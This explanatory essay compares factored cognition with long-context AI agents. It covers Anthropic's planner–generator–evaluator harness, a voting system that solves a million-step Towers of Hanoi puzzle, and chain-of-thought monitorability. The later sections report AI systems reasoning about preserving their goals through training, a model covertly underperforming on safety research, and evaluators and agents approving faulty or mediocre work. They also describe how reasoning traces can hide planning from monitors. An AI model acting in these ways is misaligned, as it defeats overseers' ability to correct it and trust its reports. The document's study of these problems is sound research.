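Anthropic changed the harness within months, in an experiment that InfoQ (2026) covered in April. An engineer at Anthropic wrote that the earlier version had required the user to provide a detailed specification, although the 2025 post describes the first session as expanding a short request. The new version had a planner that turned one to four sentences into a specification, a generator that wrote the code in stages, and an evaluator that clicked through the finished program to look for faults.

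The engineer tested the system by asking it for a program for making simple video games. The planner produced 16 features over ten stages, and the evaluator had 27 criteria for the third stage alone. The run cost more than 20 times as much as letting one agent do everything. The single agent's game looked fine but didn't respond to the controls, while the system's game could at least be played.

Newer models made parts of this structure unnecessary. The older Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context window filled, so the first harness gave each session a fresh start. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the fresh starts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the stages too. The generator then worked for over two hours on a music program without anyone dividing the job for it, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The engineer's rule was that every component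 of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date.

That trend is discouraging for factored cognition. The stages made up for a weakness in the model and disappeared once the model had overcome it. A developer who wants to split up the work because short steps are easier to supervise may soon have to pay extra to do so, which is the competitive problem that commenters on Ought's work had worried about.

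The engineer kept the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the generator built a less ambitious program. The reasons for a separate evaluator resemble Ought's reasons for moving from producing answers to judging them. Agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, and the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator self-critical. But at first the evaluator found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. The engineer had to read its logs and correct its instructions over several rounds before its grades were reasonable. Unlike Ought's judges, the evaluator could inspect the whole product.

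### A million steps, with a vote on each

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, making the steps as small as possible. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where you move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Models that write out all the moves themselves usually fail beyond five or six disks.

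A separate model call makes each move. Its prompt contains the rules, a two-part strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The call returns its move and the resulting position, which are passed to the next call. This isolates each step more strictly than any of Ought's experiments did.

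Small steps alone aren't enough. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 1,000 steps are all right is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

The chance of solving the full puzzle correctly is less than 1 in 10^450. Generating many complete solutions and voting on them would not help, because practically none would be right.

The system votes on every step instead. It keeps asking for the same move until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose that a vote is right with probability *p* and that there is only one wrong answer, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first kind has *k* more right votes than wrong ones and the second has *k* fewer, so the odds in favour of the right answer are

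(*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the odds are 999 cubed, or nearly a billion to one. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is then as follows:

| Required lead | Chance of error per step | 1,000 steps all right | 1,048,575 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 99.9% | 35% |
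| 3 | about 1 in a billion | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Even with the 10% error rate assumed earlier for human judges, a lead of eight would give about a 98% chance of completing the puzzle. This would take about ten votes per step, or more than ten million in total, which is far too many for any group of volunteers but manageable for a cheap model.

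Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, with a lead of three. It made every move correctly.

The independence assumption matters here as it did for Ought's judges. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate rose to around 10% in answers longer than about 700 tokens, so they discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

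One step still needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In both sample wrong answers for it, the model misread the bottom disk of one peg as the top one and therefore moved disk 13 onto it. The two counted as different answers only because one put the new disk at the start of the peg's list and the other put it at the end. If both had put it in the same place, their votes would have been added together, and the correct answer would have taken longer to pull ahead or might have lost.

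The researchers supplied the two-part strategy and the size of each step, though models often suggest the strategy when asked. The paper separates *insight* (finding a plan) from *execution* (carrying it out), and the puzzle tests only execution. The result therefore resembles the lambda calculus trial at Ought, on an enormous scale. It also fits Yudkowsky's description of clerks who operate a machine without knowing where it is going. If the strategy had led to a harmful outcome, the model calls would have carried it out just as reliably.

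A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to the original hypothesis because the model had to find the decomposition while it worked, as Ought's participants did. It multiplied two large numbers by repeatedly splitting the task into two simpler ones and proposing a way to combine the results. Other calls to the model voted on both the proposed splits and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above what a single call achieved. However, multiplication already has a standard method that is taught in school.

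Meyerson and colleagues consider it an open question whether some important problems are impossible to split this way, or have a right split that is too hard to find. Ought asked much the same question in 2018. The paper's 67 references include no work by Ought or Christiano.

### Long contexts and the original hypothesis

Having an agent work for hours on a whole project is a weak test of whether workers with ten minutes each can complete one. In 2025, a large context window typically held about 200,000 tokens, or some 150,000 words, which would take a person around ten hours to read. A workspace with Ought's 400-character limit held about 70 words. Anthropic's sessions are closer to the relay Christiano imagined, in which each scientist thinks for a week, and even the sceptic he was talking to expected that relay to work.

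The same caution applies to teams of agents that solve problems in mathematics or science. If one agent sees the whole proof and assigns lemmas to others, that is ordinary division of labour under a well-informed manager, and the team's success would show little about people or models who see only fragments. Success would support the hypothesis only if every agent saw little of the problem, including those that decide how to split it, and the agents found the split themselves.

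Short contexts have practical advantages even when windows are long. Anthropic advises developers to give a model the least text needed for the task, because its attention is limited, and Meyerson and colleagues argue that irrelevant text makes answers less reliable. But to leave out irrelevant text, somebody has to know what is relevant, and the researchers knew this in advance for the puzzle.

Language models could avoid many of the problems that spoiled the human trials. Every copy of a model has the same skill, an experimenter can run thousands of copies, and a fresh copy has no memory of other branches of the tree. But like Ought's volunteers, models start each short task with far more knowledge than Yudkowsky's one-day agents would have.

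### What a readable trace shows

The other half of the dispute is about where planning happens. Reasoning models provide evidence on this question that the volunteers could not provide. These models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives a structural reason to expect part of their planning to appear in it.

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer, which processes each word in a stack of layers, from bottom to top. While working on a word, a layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier words. Results from the upper layers can't return to the lower ones unless the model writes something and reads it back in. A model with 100 layers can therefore take roughly 100 steps in a row, each depending on the last, before it has to write a word. If it writes 1,000 words, it can take up to 100,000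 steps. EleutherAI's blank spaces fit this account, because they gave GPT-3 more places to compute but no way to send a result back to the bottom layers.

When a task needs a long enough chain of dependent steps, a model has to write out some of its reasoning. People can usually understand this text because models learn to write from human language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes this *necessity* from a *propensity*, where a model writes down reasoning it could have done silently. Only necessity gives much assurance that the reasoning will appear in the text, and it is often unclear which one produced a particular trace.

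The argument applies to how many steps a model can take in a row, but not to how many possibilities it can compare side by side within those steps, so a short search over many plans could take place entirely inside the network. A trace can also leave out reasoning that influenced the answer, so a harmless-looking trace does not prove that the reasoning was harmless. Some dangerous actions may need little thought. The argument also depends on the Transformer, and researchers are already developing designs that can reason at length without words.

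*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring the *legibility* of traces, meaning whether a reader can follow the text, and their *coverage*, meaning whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Relay tested something like coverage every ten minutes, when a stranger had to continue the work from the notes alone.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* also cites direct evidence of planning inside a model, from 2025 work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line, the model represented possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", and then wrote a line that led up to one of them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with another suitable word. The model did not write any of this planning down.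 In the same research, it added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done so, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

These findings confirm that trained networks can plan ahead without writing the plan down, as writers on hidden search expected. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and the researchers could read part of it. Choosing a rhyme in advance is very different from searching through strategies for reaching a goal in the world.

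### Plans about training, in plain English

The traces themselves have shown a more worrying kind of planning. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) examined transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Some traces contain reasoning about how the model's present actions might affect its later training, for example that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. The researchers had not tried to provoke this, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

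This is consequentialist cognition, and in these cases the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes a trace in which the model calls resisting shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep those goals through training. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during trial-and-error training.

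Both sides of the old argument can find support in these transcripts. A trained system reasoned about preserving its goals, as Yudkowsky's account of planning leads one to expect, but it did so in sentences anyone can read, which that account made seem unlikely. The transcripts don't establish that the written reasons caused the actions. They also give only a minimum for how often such reasoning occurs, since nobody can count the cases that left no written sign.

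Readable text can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that after long training by trial and error, some traces contained such elaborate reasoning about the test that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was being tested. OpenAI also reported that in most sessions where that model underperformed on safety research, its trace contained no obvious decision to do so (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*).

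These cases complicate Stuhlmüller and Byun's 2022 advice to supervise how a model works and not just its results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that training directly on the trace may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

### One long trace and many isolated workers

Although a long trace looks like a chain of short steps, it differs from factored cognition with one participant in what can pass from one step to the next without being written. In the Hanoi system, each call receives only the written position from the calls before it. A model writing a trace can still use much of what it computed internally for earlier words, so an understanding can build up across the text without appearing in it, which isolated workspaces were meant to prevent.

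| System | Who decided how to split the work | What one worker sees | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The players | The whole problem and all notes | A shared document |
| Mosaic | The participants | One question and its material | Written questions and answers |
| Anthropic's 2025 harness | Engineers set the routine, and a model listed the features | As much of the project as fits | Code, a log and a feature list |
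| Hanoi system of Meyerson and colleagues | The researchers | The strategy, one move and one position | One move and one position |
| Their multiplication system | The model, with votes | One subproblem | Written subanswers |
| A single reasoning trace | The model | Everything so far | The text and internal results |

The difference also affects what a person can check. Someone who doubts a move in the Hanoi system can rerun it with the same input and compare the results. Meyerson and colleagues expect such narrow steps to make auditing easier and to leave agents less room to act together in harmful ways. A paragraph from the middle of a trace doesn't come with a complete record of what influenced it. Anthropic's sessions fall in between, because everything passed between them is in files, but each session includes hours of less visible work.

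Much of the design of the systems with separate workers had already appeared in the human experiments. Relay's players had found most of Anthropic's routine by 2018, and Ought had decided by 2019 that several people should vote on each subtask. Neither result seems to have influenced the later designs. Anthropic credited its routine to the everyday habits of good software engineers, and Meyerson and colleagues drew on older methods of error correction in computing.

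Ought expected readable reasoning to come from workers who could share their thinking only by writing it down. It did not anticipate the long reasoning traces of reasoning models, which a single model writes for its own use with access to the whole problem.
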